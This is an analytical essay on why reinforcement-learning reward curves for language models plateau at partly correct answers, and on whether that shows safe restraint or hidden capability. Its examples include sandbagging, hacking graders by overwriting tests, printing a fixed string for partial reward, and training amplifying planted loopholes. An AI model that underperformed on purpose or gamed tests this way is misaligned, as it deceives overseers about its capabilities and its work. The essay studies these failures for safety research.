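# Partial-Credit Plateaus in Language-Model Training: Safe Restraint or Hidden Capability

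## What a partial-credit plateau is and why its safety is disputed

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score, or reward, can be 1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else, or it can include partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes. A partial-credit plateau is a stretch of training in which the model reliably gets part of the task right, but its partial credit has stopped rising and full solutions stay rare or absent.

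Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a clear case of a partial-credit plateau in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write programs for a puzzle game in a syntax they had invented, and rewarded it for the share of tests passed. The score rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 passing every test.

This curve can be reassuring about the safety of such a model. A model that keeps giving partly correct answers seems to show mild optimization, meaning it pursues a goal without pushing its score as high as possible, so it may have less reason to take risks or cheat. The curve can also be worrying if it hides what the model could do under other training. Which view is closer to the truth depends on why the training stopped where it did.

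### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. This makes it a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning discussed here, and a rollout is one sampled attempt at a task. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward on that task. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable.

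Nobody knows the policy's average exactly, so the algorithm has to estimate it. An older method, PPO, trains a second model for the purpose. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second model, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains, and compares several rollouts on the same task with one another. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the simplest form of the advantage is

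$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

The usual version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed under an all-or-nothing reward, the mean reward is 0.25, so before this division each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the text of the two successes more likely and the text of the six failures less likely.

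If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage, so the task contributes nothing to the update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the dead zone. Ordinary GRPO left about 65% of that paper's hard problems unsolved, even with sixteen attempts at each. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the result as exploration stagnation, in which the model cannot learn from problems it never solves. Eight successes also contribute nothing, because the advantages depend only on differences within the group.

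Rare success is not much better than none. A policy that solves a task in 1% of attempts will produce at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight ($1 - 0.99^8$). The same kind of calculation underlies pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, estimate it by sampling $n$ programs, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counting the number $c$ that pass every test:

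$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ is correct. With a large $k$, the measure helps separate tasks a model rarely solves from tasks it never solves. Sun and colleagues' base model scored zero at pass@128.

Long tasks make the problem worse. A policy that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a twenty-step task about once in 1,250 attempts. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) simulated a long task on which a single success took more than 12 million samples. Partial credit is appealing because an attempt that passes five tests scores above one that passes three, so rewards within the group differ again. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed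 substantially cut the fraction of groups with no signal.

Under GRPO, passing one extra test can produce as strong an update as solving the whole task. Suppose seven rollouts score 0.6 and the eighth scores 0.7. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single full solution among seven total failures gets the same advantage. Li and colleagues suspect that this amplification helps explain why, in their own runs, partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO but did not raise final performance.

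### A task with ten tests

Suppose a program must pass ten tests. The policy can write a cautious program that always passes six, or attempt an ambitious rewrite that passes all ten with probability $p$ and none otherwise.

The cautious program always gets partial credit of 0.6, while the rewrite gets $p$ on average, so their expected rewards are equal at $p = 0.6$. At $p = 0.3$, a policy that always chooses the cautious program scores twice as much on average as one that always attempts the rewrite, so training that ends in caution has found the better choice. At $p = 0.8$, the cautious policy scores 0.2 less per attempt on average, so training that ends there has failed to maximize reward. In both cases, the reward curve is flat at 0.6 and the policy produces no full solutions.

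Under an all-or-nothing reward the cautious program earns 0 and the rewrite still earns $p$, so the rewrite is the better choice at any $p$ above zero. (Being the better choice does not make it learnable. At $p = 0.001$, more than 99% of groups of eight would be empty of successes even if the policy attempted nothing but rewrites.)

The example assumes that a failed rewrite fails every test and that $p$ is fixed. In practice, failed rewrites seldom fail every test. If one still passes a share $f$ of the tests, the break-even point drops to $(0.6 - f)/(1 - f)$, which is one third at $f = 0.4$. The policy might also get better at the rewrite with practice, in which case caution at $p = 0.3$ would be the best choice only for the policy as it stood at the time.

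Partial credit can also favour incomplete work even when no gamble is involved. Fu and colleagues point out that a naive scheme can give a higher reward to an attempt that collects many intermediate results but never finishes than to one that reaches the goal by a different route. More training would not fix this, because the mistake is in the reward.

### Four causes of the same behaviour

A policy may keep submitting the six-test program because that program is the reward's true optimum, as it is at $p = 0.3$.

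It may instead be stalled learning. Say $p$ is 0.8, but the policy attempts the rewrite in only one rollout per thousand. More than 99% of groups of eight then contain only cautious programs, all scoring 0.6, so the advantages are zero, as they are when everything fails. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified kind of policy, a stall of this general sort can last arbitrarily long. Partial credit worked well in some of their experiments, and they conclude that it is "not universally beneficial or harmful".

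A limit of ability would look the same. In this case $p$ is zero for any rewrite the model can write, so sampling more attempts finds nothing. This cause overlaps with the case where the plateau is the reward's true optimum, because there a lack of skill keeps $p$ at 0.3 and makes caution earn more reward.

The remaining possibility is that the model holds back deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluations and lists it among the abilities a model would need to evade human control. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) stresses that a sandbagging model, unlike one that simply fails, has the capability and suppresses it in some contexts. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025)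 looks for a statistical test that could distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure using only a sequence of scores, for when evaluators can't access the model's internals. All three sources discuss tests of a model's abilities, not training. To keep holding back throughout training, a model would probably have to do it in nearly every attempt, because any full solution in a group of cautious ones would earn a large advantage and become more likely.

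"Satisficing" describes what the policy does at a plateau but leaves all four causes open. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1956, from "satisfy" and "suffice", for accepting an option that meets a threshold instead of seeking the best one. A plateau looks like this from outside, but Simon's decision-maker stops searching on reaching the threshold, and GRPO has no such threshold. It reinforces a rollout that scores 0.7 among others at 0.6, even if 0.6 would be acceptable. Behaviour alone also cannot separate a satisficer from a maximizer with a different objective, because picking any acceptable option is mathematically the same as maximizing a reward of 1 for acceptable options and 0 for the rest.

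A safe-looking result can have a cause unrelated to safety. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid puzzles. One puzzle has a tile that can shut the agent down and a hidden safety score that penalizes the agent for avoiding the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum, but its written reasoning misidentified the tile as an item to collect.

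### The two safety readings

One view, which may be called the restraint reading, is that a plateau is mild and fairly safe. The ten-test example gives this view some support. Reward hacking means earning the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by overwriting the tests. Suppose a hack earns 1 with probability $h$ and 0 if the grader catches it. If the model cannot fully solve the task honestly, an all-or-nothing reward means that hacking raises its expected reward whenever $h$ is above zero. With partial credit, the model can earn a sure 0.6 without hacking, so a hack raises its expected reward only if $h$ is above 0.6.

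This reading applies older arguments for mild optimization, such as those for quantilizers (agents that sample from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions), to a training curve that those arguments did not address. Some recent essays make related points without discussing partial-credit plateaus. The blogger 1a3orn (2026), in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, suggests that many training tasks never reward a model for reporting that it is stuck. Only persistence can earn reward on these tasks, so the model learns to keep trying and to look for ever smaller flaws in the grader. 1a3orn calls these guesses speculative. If they are right, rewarding honest partial work might relieve some of this pressure, though the essay does not claim so. *We need to RL less* (2026) attributes reward hacking to training too hard at the edge of a model's competence, and proposes using tasks that the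 model passes in about four tries. A commenter replied that few people would give up the capabilities at stake.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that an AI with a secure reward has less to gain from subverting its developers, but concedes that it might "try less hard" and that the method would fail for an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. The argument applies less well to a plateau because the secure reward in that proposal is close to the maximum. A policy stuck at 0.6 can still gain 0.4, so it has more to gain from overwriting the tests than a policy that honestly passes all ten. If a failed hack leaves the six passes intact, and $h$ is the probability that the hack succeeds, the expected reward from hacking is $0.6 + 0.4h$, which is more than 0.6 for any $h$ above zero. The plateau therefore discourages hacking only if a failed hack loses the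 partial credit.

On the hidden-capability reading, a plateau reflects one reward and one training run, and is weak evidence of the most the model can do. The best example is an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who warmed a model up on partial credit and then switched to an all-or-nothing reward. Full solutions stayed below 1% of attempts for some 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%. Their own conclusion is about what reinforcement learning can teach. The safety inference drawn from their result is that anyone who had judged the model by its plateau would have been badly wrong. Sandbagging research raises the same concern, that measured capability can understate real capability, but the inference here doesn't assume that the model underperforms strategically. "Hidden" can also mean either an ability that the model has but does not display or one that it would gain from further training.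 A model that failed at pass@128, where one success in 128 attempts is enough, is better evidence for the second.

The two readings are not strict opposites. A policy could hack less while it sits on a plateau and still be capable of far more. They do lead to different expectations:

| What happens next | Restraint reading | Hidden-capability reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues on the same reward | Answers stay partly correct and hacks stay rare | The plateau ends once sampling turns up a full solution or a hack |
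| Trainers switch to an all-or-nothing reward | The reason for caution disappears, so gambles and hacks both increase | Full solutions may rise far above anything the plateau suggested |
| The task offers a loophole | The policy leaves it alone unless it is close to a sure thing | Training amplifies the loophole after a few chance discoveries |

Some evidence already counts against relying on hacks being rare. The AI company Prime Intellect planted hidden rewards in instruction-following tasks and found that training amplified even behaviour that initially appeared in close to 0% of attempts. It reported no safe threshold of rarity and described rare hacks as "just slow". Those tasks had deliberate loopholes, so the result does not show how much partial credit would delay a hack. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles, models of up to 14 billion parameters got stuck in locally rewarding strategies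 before finding safer ones. The puzzles did not give partial credit in the sense used here, but settling early kept those models unsafe.

Models can exploit partial credit itself. *Agnostics* (2025) trained models to write Lua programs and gave a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but produced wrong output. The partial reward climbed faster than the full one. In many of the answers inspected, the model announced a "draft" and ignored the problem, sometimes just printing a fixed string such as "0". Such answers are reward hacks that earn 0.2 with almost no risk. The trained models also scored well below a comparison model on full solutions. Li and colleagues describe a less blatant form, in which brute-force programs and programs fitted to the supplied tests earn high pass rates, while a nearly correct program with one small error can score lower.

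## Theory of agents: when stopping at "good enough" is safer

The best arguments for the restraint reading come from work on idealized agents, much of it older than the practice of rewarding language models for passing tests. That work is about how to build an agent that optimizes mildly. In the usual illustration, someone tells an agent to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer might go on to guard the car and paint many others, because each extra step slightly raises the chance that at least one car is pink.

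An agent can still pursue a goal to extremes when its reward is capped. Suppose it earns 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain of earning the 1, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) therefore keeps trying to raise its chance of success. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 can stop earlier, but the 0.9999 plan also meets that threshold, and the rule gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

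Mildness would also make flaws in other safeguards less dangerous. An agent that tries to minimize its side effects as hard as it can will find any flaw in how its designers measured them, while a mild agent might never find it.

The argument for welcoming a plateau has three steps, and the last two hold only under certain conditions. First, any proxy reward differs somewhere from what the designers want, which is hard to dispute. Second, agents reach the worst differences by optimizing the proxy to extremes. Third, a policy that has settled at 0.6 isn't doing this, so it should mostly stay where the proxy and the goal agree.

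### When a higher score stops helping

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Curse*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this from any strong optimizer. Even if the measure is right on average, searching for its highest values also favors cases where it is too high.

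Whether the search causes harm depends on what the agent has to give up. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world with two good features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy measures only happiness. Maximizing it leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so true utility is about 4.25. A world that starts at (3, 3) loses utility, since it had 6, while a world that starts at (2, 2) gains slightly, since it had 4.

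Even in the world that starts at (2, 2), stopping early gives a better result. Happiness can rise to 4 with no loss of beauty, which brings true utility to 6. Gaining the last quarter-point of happiness then undoes most of that increase in utility. For a program, beauty corresponds to readability and behaviour on untested inputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measured score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. Most of their results depend on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Very large errors almost never happen if the tail is light, but if it is heavy they are frequent enough to dominate the highest scores, though still uncommon.

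Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attempts have a true quality of 5 and the other 100 have a true quality of 8, so the average is 5.3. The grader is accurate except for a bug that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to one score in a hundred. If we keep every attempt that scores at least 8, about 109 remain, made up of the 100 good ones and nine ordinary ones whose scores the bug raised. Their average quality is about 7.75. If we instead keep only attempts that score at least 100, about nine remain, nearly all of them ordinary, and the average quality is back at 5.3, the same as with no selection. If the grader's errors never exceeded two points, every attempt scoring above 7 would be a good one, and raising the threshold further could not lower the average quality.

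In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes for errors that are independent of true quality. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to its starting point if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows as far as true quality can go if they are sufficiently light-tailed. Kwa et al. note that this kind of selection could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. So stopping at "good enough" does not by itself protect a satisficer. In the example, an agent that accepts any score of at least 8 and one that insists on 100 are both satisficers, but only the lower threshold helps.

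Selecting for high scores can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, for one family of heavy-tailed errors, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. When the overall correlation is 0.9, their rough guide for thick tails is to keep at least the top 49% of options. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

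They also simulated a recommender system whose designers had underestimated how addictive its recommendations were. Among 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the one with the best measured score (61,099) scored only 986 on the true goal. The best setting for users scored 56,539 on both measures. Accepting a measured score about 7% lower could therefore have made the true score 57 times higher, but only if someone knew which lower-scoring setting to pick.

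In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the strong assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two jointly follow a normal distribution, which has light tails, and the goal varies more than the error, then pushing the score higher keeps raising the goal. They call this case benign, even though the score becomes a poor guide among the very best options. In another example, the options with the least true value tend to have the largest errors. There the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Knowing how heavy the tail is would therefore not be enough to decide whether a policy should stop at 0.6.

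Partial credit is bounded, since the share of tests passed can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, in which a policy earns an enormous average reward but is no more useful than the base model. But a bounded score does not limit the harm a policy can do. A program can pass every test and also delete a customer's database. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when performance on the true goal can fall very far, the discrepancy between it and the measured score may have a heavy tail even if the measured score does not.

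A reward curve doesn't show when further optimization starts to do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate that point in advance because they can't write down their true goal in full. It proposes limiting optimization on principle, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

This is probably the best recent argument for welcoming a plateau, but it better supports a deliberate stop, where developers choose the safety margin. The reward and the learning algorithm determine where a plateau falls, which may be before or after the harmful point. The Lua-writing models that earned 0.2 out of a maximum reward of 1 by printing a fixed string were already past that point.

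### Quantilizers and their bound

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* summarizes her results. The design starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ (measured by probability under $D$), and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With $q = 1$, it copies $D$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions with some probability under $D$.

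The safety bound takes two steps. Discarding all but a fraction $q$ of the probability multiplies the rest by at most $1/q$, so the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ for any action $a$ satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. Averaging over actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

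If $q = 0.1$ and the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The proof requires that costs are never negative. Suppose half the actions in $D$ carry a hidden cost of 1 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1. The average cost is zero, so the bound for a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, which is twice the average, is also zero. But if the costly half scores higher on the proxy, the quantilizer picks only from that half and incurs a cost of 1 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only copying the trusted distribution keeps a guarantee.

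We can use the same reasoning to test any policy, even one not designed as a quantilizer. If a policy makes some action $t$ times as likely as the trusted distribution $D$ does, and all the hidden harm comes from that action, the policy's expected harm is $t$ times that of $D$. The worst case therefore depends on the largest factor by which the policy raises the probability of any action. For a given limit on that factor, quantilizing gets the most proxy utility.

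Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In one, an agent rewarded for leaning forward learned to lean until it fell over instead of hopping ahead. Carey approximated quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the proxy. A strict quantilizer ($q = 0.01$) also clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than this plain imitation on the other two, including the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

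MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is a concern for language models because a long task involves many choices. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that selects separately at each of three steps can make a particular three-step plan 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The agent would have to quantilize over whole plans to limit the increase to a factor of ten.

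### Does a plateaued policy get the guarantee?

Taylor's bound can be applied to plateaus, although this application is not a published result. Suppose the base model gives partly correct answers that score 0.6 in 20% of attempts and never scores higher, and that training only removes the other 80%. Each remaining answer becomes exactly five times as likely as before ($1/0.2$), so expected harm can rise at most fivefold, for example from 0.001 to 0.005. Under these assumptions, the plateau would be a quantilizer with $q = 0.2$, and Taylor's proof would support the restraint reading.

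Reinforcement learning doesn't normally work by removal alone. It can also change the mix among the answers that remain, and then the bound fails. Say that one kind of partly correct answer does damage worth 10, and that the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. That accounts for the whole base cost of 0.001. Training could leave this kind of answer at its natural share of the partly correct ones, or it could shift weight towards it:

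| Policy | Share of damaging answers | Expected cost | Multiple of base cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% | 0.001 | 1 |
| Only partly correct answers kept, same mix | 0.05% | 0.005 | 5 |
| As above, with 1% of answers moved to the damaging kind | 1.05% | 0.105 | 105 |
| Half of all answers of the damaging kind | 50% | 5 | 5,000 |

Every trained policy in the table scores 0.6 on every attempt, so we can't distinguish them by the reward curve. Training amplified the use of Prime Intellect's planted loopholes from close to 0% of attempts, which suggests that large amplification factors occur in practice.

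Developers often try to limit drift with a penalty on KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the base model's. An average can miss the problem. In the table, moving 1% of answers to the damaging kind raises the KL divergence only from 1.61 to 1.63, while the expected cost becomes 21 times as large. Kwa and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average reward one cares to name with as small a divergence as one likes, by producing outputs with enormous rewards very rarely. (The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, so they present this mainly as a risk for future rewards.)

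There is one special case in which the penalty restores the bound. Suppose training maximizes average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model $D$, and completely succeeds. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]},$$

where $R$ is the reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so the mix among the 0.6 answers stays as it was. The denominator is at least $e^{R(a)/\beta}$ times the base model's chance of scoring $R(a)$ or more. No answer can therefore become more likely by more than one over that chance, which for the 0.6 answers is again a factor of five.

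This supports the restraint reading, but for few plateaus, because it applies only when training reaches the optimum, and a policy whose learning has stalled has not reached it. The limit is also very loose for rare behaviour that scores above the plateau. If the base model finds a full-reward hack once in a million attempts, then under the formula that hack could become up to a million times as likely.

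Finally, the base model has to be trustworthy. If its expected harm is high, a limit of five times that harm gives little protection. A base model that has already gone through reinforcement learning on other tasks may have learned bad behavior from them.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that even a genuine satisficer might not remain one. Other things equal, a maximizer achieves, on average, at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. So a satisficer that can reach its threshold can also do so by turning itself into a maximizer. For an agent that can edit its own code, this may well be easier.

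The commenter BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine because it is enough, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten and could expect nine, which meets her threshold.

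Much of the discussion was about how to define a satisficer. One commenter proposed building the threshold into the utility function, so that utility stops growing at nine paperclips. The agent would then be indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology. Another reply was that an agent that picks its whole strategy in advance doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it would plan to refuse the nine paperclips. That makes it behave like a maximizer in Sally's game, but when several strategies meet the threshold, it can still choose among them by its original rule.

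Quantilizing supplies that rule, unlike satisficing alone. Building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice, as MIRI concedes, but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted distribution hands one task in a million to an unrestrained maximizer, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 100,000 tasks.

This protection comes entirely from the trusted distribution. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent, so a successor might drop it. The choice of distribution matters just as much for a quantilizer that never changes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses, among other decision rules, quantilizers whose trusted distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. A uniform distribution gives ordinary behaviour no extra weight, so a quantilizer built on it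 does not inherit human caution.

### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to give the agent an upper limit as well. Its utility would be 1 if the expected number of paperclips lay between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent that became a paperclip maximizer would then overshoot this range and score 0.

Aspiration-based agents use a similar idea. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, called the aspiration, instead of making it as large as possible. For example, a shopper who wants four apples on average, but can only buy packs of three, could buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. For longer tasks, the agent passes an adjusted target from each step to the next. If its model of the world is right, it can meet any target between the lowest and highest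 expected totals it could achieve.

An agent designed to meet a target on average isn't safe for that reason alone. If told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, it could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Researchers behind these designs see their main advantage as the choice they leave to designers. Many policies meet a target, while few achieve a maximum, so designers can favour those with less extreme actions or smaller side effects.

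This answers part of Armstrong's objection, since an agent that became a maximizer of the same quantity would miss its target. But it gives little support to the restraint reading. The proposal requires a decision procedure that people write by hand and combine with a model of the world, and it rules out a single large network that learns how to decide during training. GRPO also sets no upper limit on the score, whereas an agent with an aspiration of 0.6 would treat a score of 0.7 as an overshoot to balance out.

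### Policies that do not rewrite themselves

A language model in ordinary training can't edit its own weights, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to it in its original form. The problems with proxies and with the shifting mix of answers still apply, because neither involves self-modification.

An agent can also delegate the optimization to a program. A coding agent that can run programs could write one that tries thousands of candidate solutions against the tests and returns the best scorer. Writing such a program is not unusual, but the answer the agent submits has been strongly selected on the proxy. The quantilizer's defence is weak here because it relies on delegation to a maximizer being rare in the trusted distribution, and programmers often write search programs. How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. A model that can only write one answer, with no access to the tests,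 can't delegate to such a search.

During training, the closest equivalent to Armstrong's self-rewriting satisficer is the learning algorithm, which keeps pushing the policy towards higher reward. A policy that looks like a satisficer at 0.6 can therefore become more like a maximizer once sampling finds better-scoring answers. The model doesn't have to foresee or plan this change, so in that respect a plateau is less stable than Armstrong's satisficer, which has to work out that changing itself would help.

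Freezing the weights closes this route, and the restraint reading is strongest for a frozen policy. The mix of answers on a given kind of task then stays the same, so developers can estimate its average harm by sampling, without any theorem about quantilizers. If 3,000 independent samples contain no damaging answer, the true rate of such answers on those tasks is probably below 0.1%. That estimate would not apply to tasks with new loopholes, and the average harm could still be high if the rare failures were severe enough.

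## Theory of training: why learning stalls at partly correct answers

A policy can settle on a partly correct answer even when it sometimes gives a better one that earns more reward. Shang and colleagues worked out the mathematics of one way this happens. Training raises the probability of common answers faster than that of rare ones, so a common answer with a fairly good reward can get so far ahead that progress almost stops. This explanation involves no threshold, caution or plan.

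### How training moves probability

Their model has one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a score called a logit, $\ell(y)$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\ell(y)}}{\sum_z e^{\ell(z)}}.$$

Raising one output's logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises its probability by $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))\delta$ and takes that probability from the other outputs in proportion to what they had. If $r(y)$ is the output's reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward, the net effect on $V$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)\,\delta$. The bracket is the output's advantage, $A(y)$. Training moves each logit in proportion to how much the move would raise $V$, so

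$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y).$$

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) already gives a version of this expression for tasks with many steps. The factor $A(y)$ is largest for the best output, and $\pi(y)$ is largest for the output the policy produces most often. If one answer has twice the advantage of another but a tenth of its probability, its logit grows only a fifth as fast.

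### Three outputs

Suppose a policy gives a bad answer with probability 0.79 (reward $-1$), a mediocre one with probability 0.20 (reward $0.8$) and the best one with probability 0.01 (reward $1$). Its average reward is $0.79(-1) + 0.20(0.8) + 0.01(1) = -0.62$.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.79 | −1 | −0.38 | −0.300 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.284 |
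| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.0162 |

The best output has the largest advantage, yet the mediocre output's logit grows about 17 times as fast.

It would be a mistake to conclude from these rates that the best output's probability falls at once. A probability depends on all the logits together, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\Big(\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2A(z)\Big).$$

The sum here is about −0.18 because the bad output's logit is dropping quickly. The best output's probability therefore initially rises at $0.01 \times (0.0162 + 0.18) \approx 0.002$ per unit of time, but the mediocre output's probability rises about 47 times as fast.

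In a numerical solution of the equations, the best output's probability peaks at about 1.3%, around the time the mediocre output's reaches half. After 10 units of time, the mediocre output is at 95% and the best is at 0.6% and still falling. The best output bottoms out at around 0.05% and takes over only after roughly 10,000 units. (A unit is ten training steps at the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues used in their simulations.) The reward would climb quickly from −0.62 to nearly 0.8, then stay flat for more than 99% of the time it takes the best output to take over.

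If the mediocre output instead earns −1, the same as the bad one, the best output takes over after about 35 units, about 300 times sooner than with partial credit. The difference grows when the best output starts out rarer. Starting it at 0.1% instead of 1% makes the wait about 100 times longer with partial credit, but only about 10 times longer without it.

A developer who chose between the two rewards by the strength of the initial signal would choose the one that stalls. Reward variance, a common indicator of how much a policy has to learn from, starts at about 0.54 with partial credit and 0.04 without it. Shang and colleagues note that in their theorem, too, the reward that stalls has the higher variance at the start, and that this variance collapses during training as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output.

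### Why bad answers prolong the stall

The mediocre output keeps gaining probability even after the policy gives it almost every time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) traces this to the remaining bad answers, which pull the average reward slightly below the mediocre reward and so give the mediocre output a small positive advantage. Because the mediocre output's probability is close to 1, that advantage raises its logit at nearly full strength. The best output's advantage is much larger but has almost no effect on its own logit because that output is so rare.

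Their own example has rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary training needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from the second-best option. Close to that option, the best output's logit grows fastest only if

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{worst})} \ge \frac{r(\text{second}) - r(\text{worst})}{2\,\big(r(\text{best}) - r(\text{second})\big)}.$$

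The right-hand side is 4 for their rewards and 4.5 for the three outputs in the table. The model therefore cannot leave the plateau until bad answers are rarer than the best one by that factor. Bad answers disappear slowly because their logits also change in proportion to their probabilities.

The formula also bears on how generous partial credit should be. If the worst program scores 0 and a full solution scores 1, a program that passes six tests in ten gives a ratio of 0.75, so the best output can start to gain on it while still rarer than the worst. A program that passes 99 tests in 100 gives a ratio of 49.5. On this account, nearly correct answers are the most likely to trap a policy for a long time.

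### The theorem

The theorem by Shang and colleagues compares two training runs that start from the same policy. The possible outputs are one best output, one mediocre output and a set of bad outputs with equal rewards. The first run gives the mediocre output its true, intermediate reward, and the second gives it the same reward as the bad ones. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best output. The first run takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$ units of time to get close to the best output's reward, and the second takes at most a constant times $p^{-1}$. As $p$ shrinks, the extra delay in the first run grows without bound.

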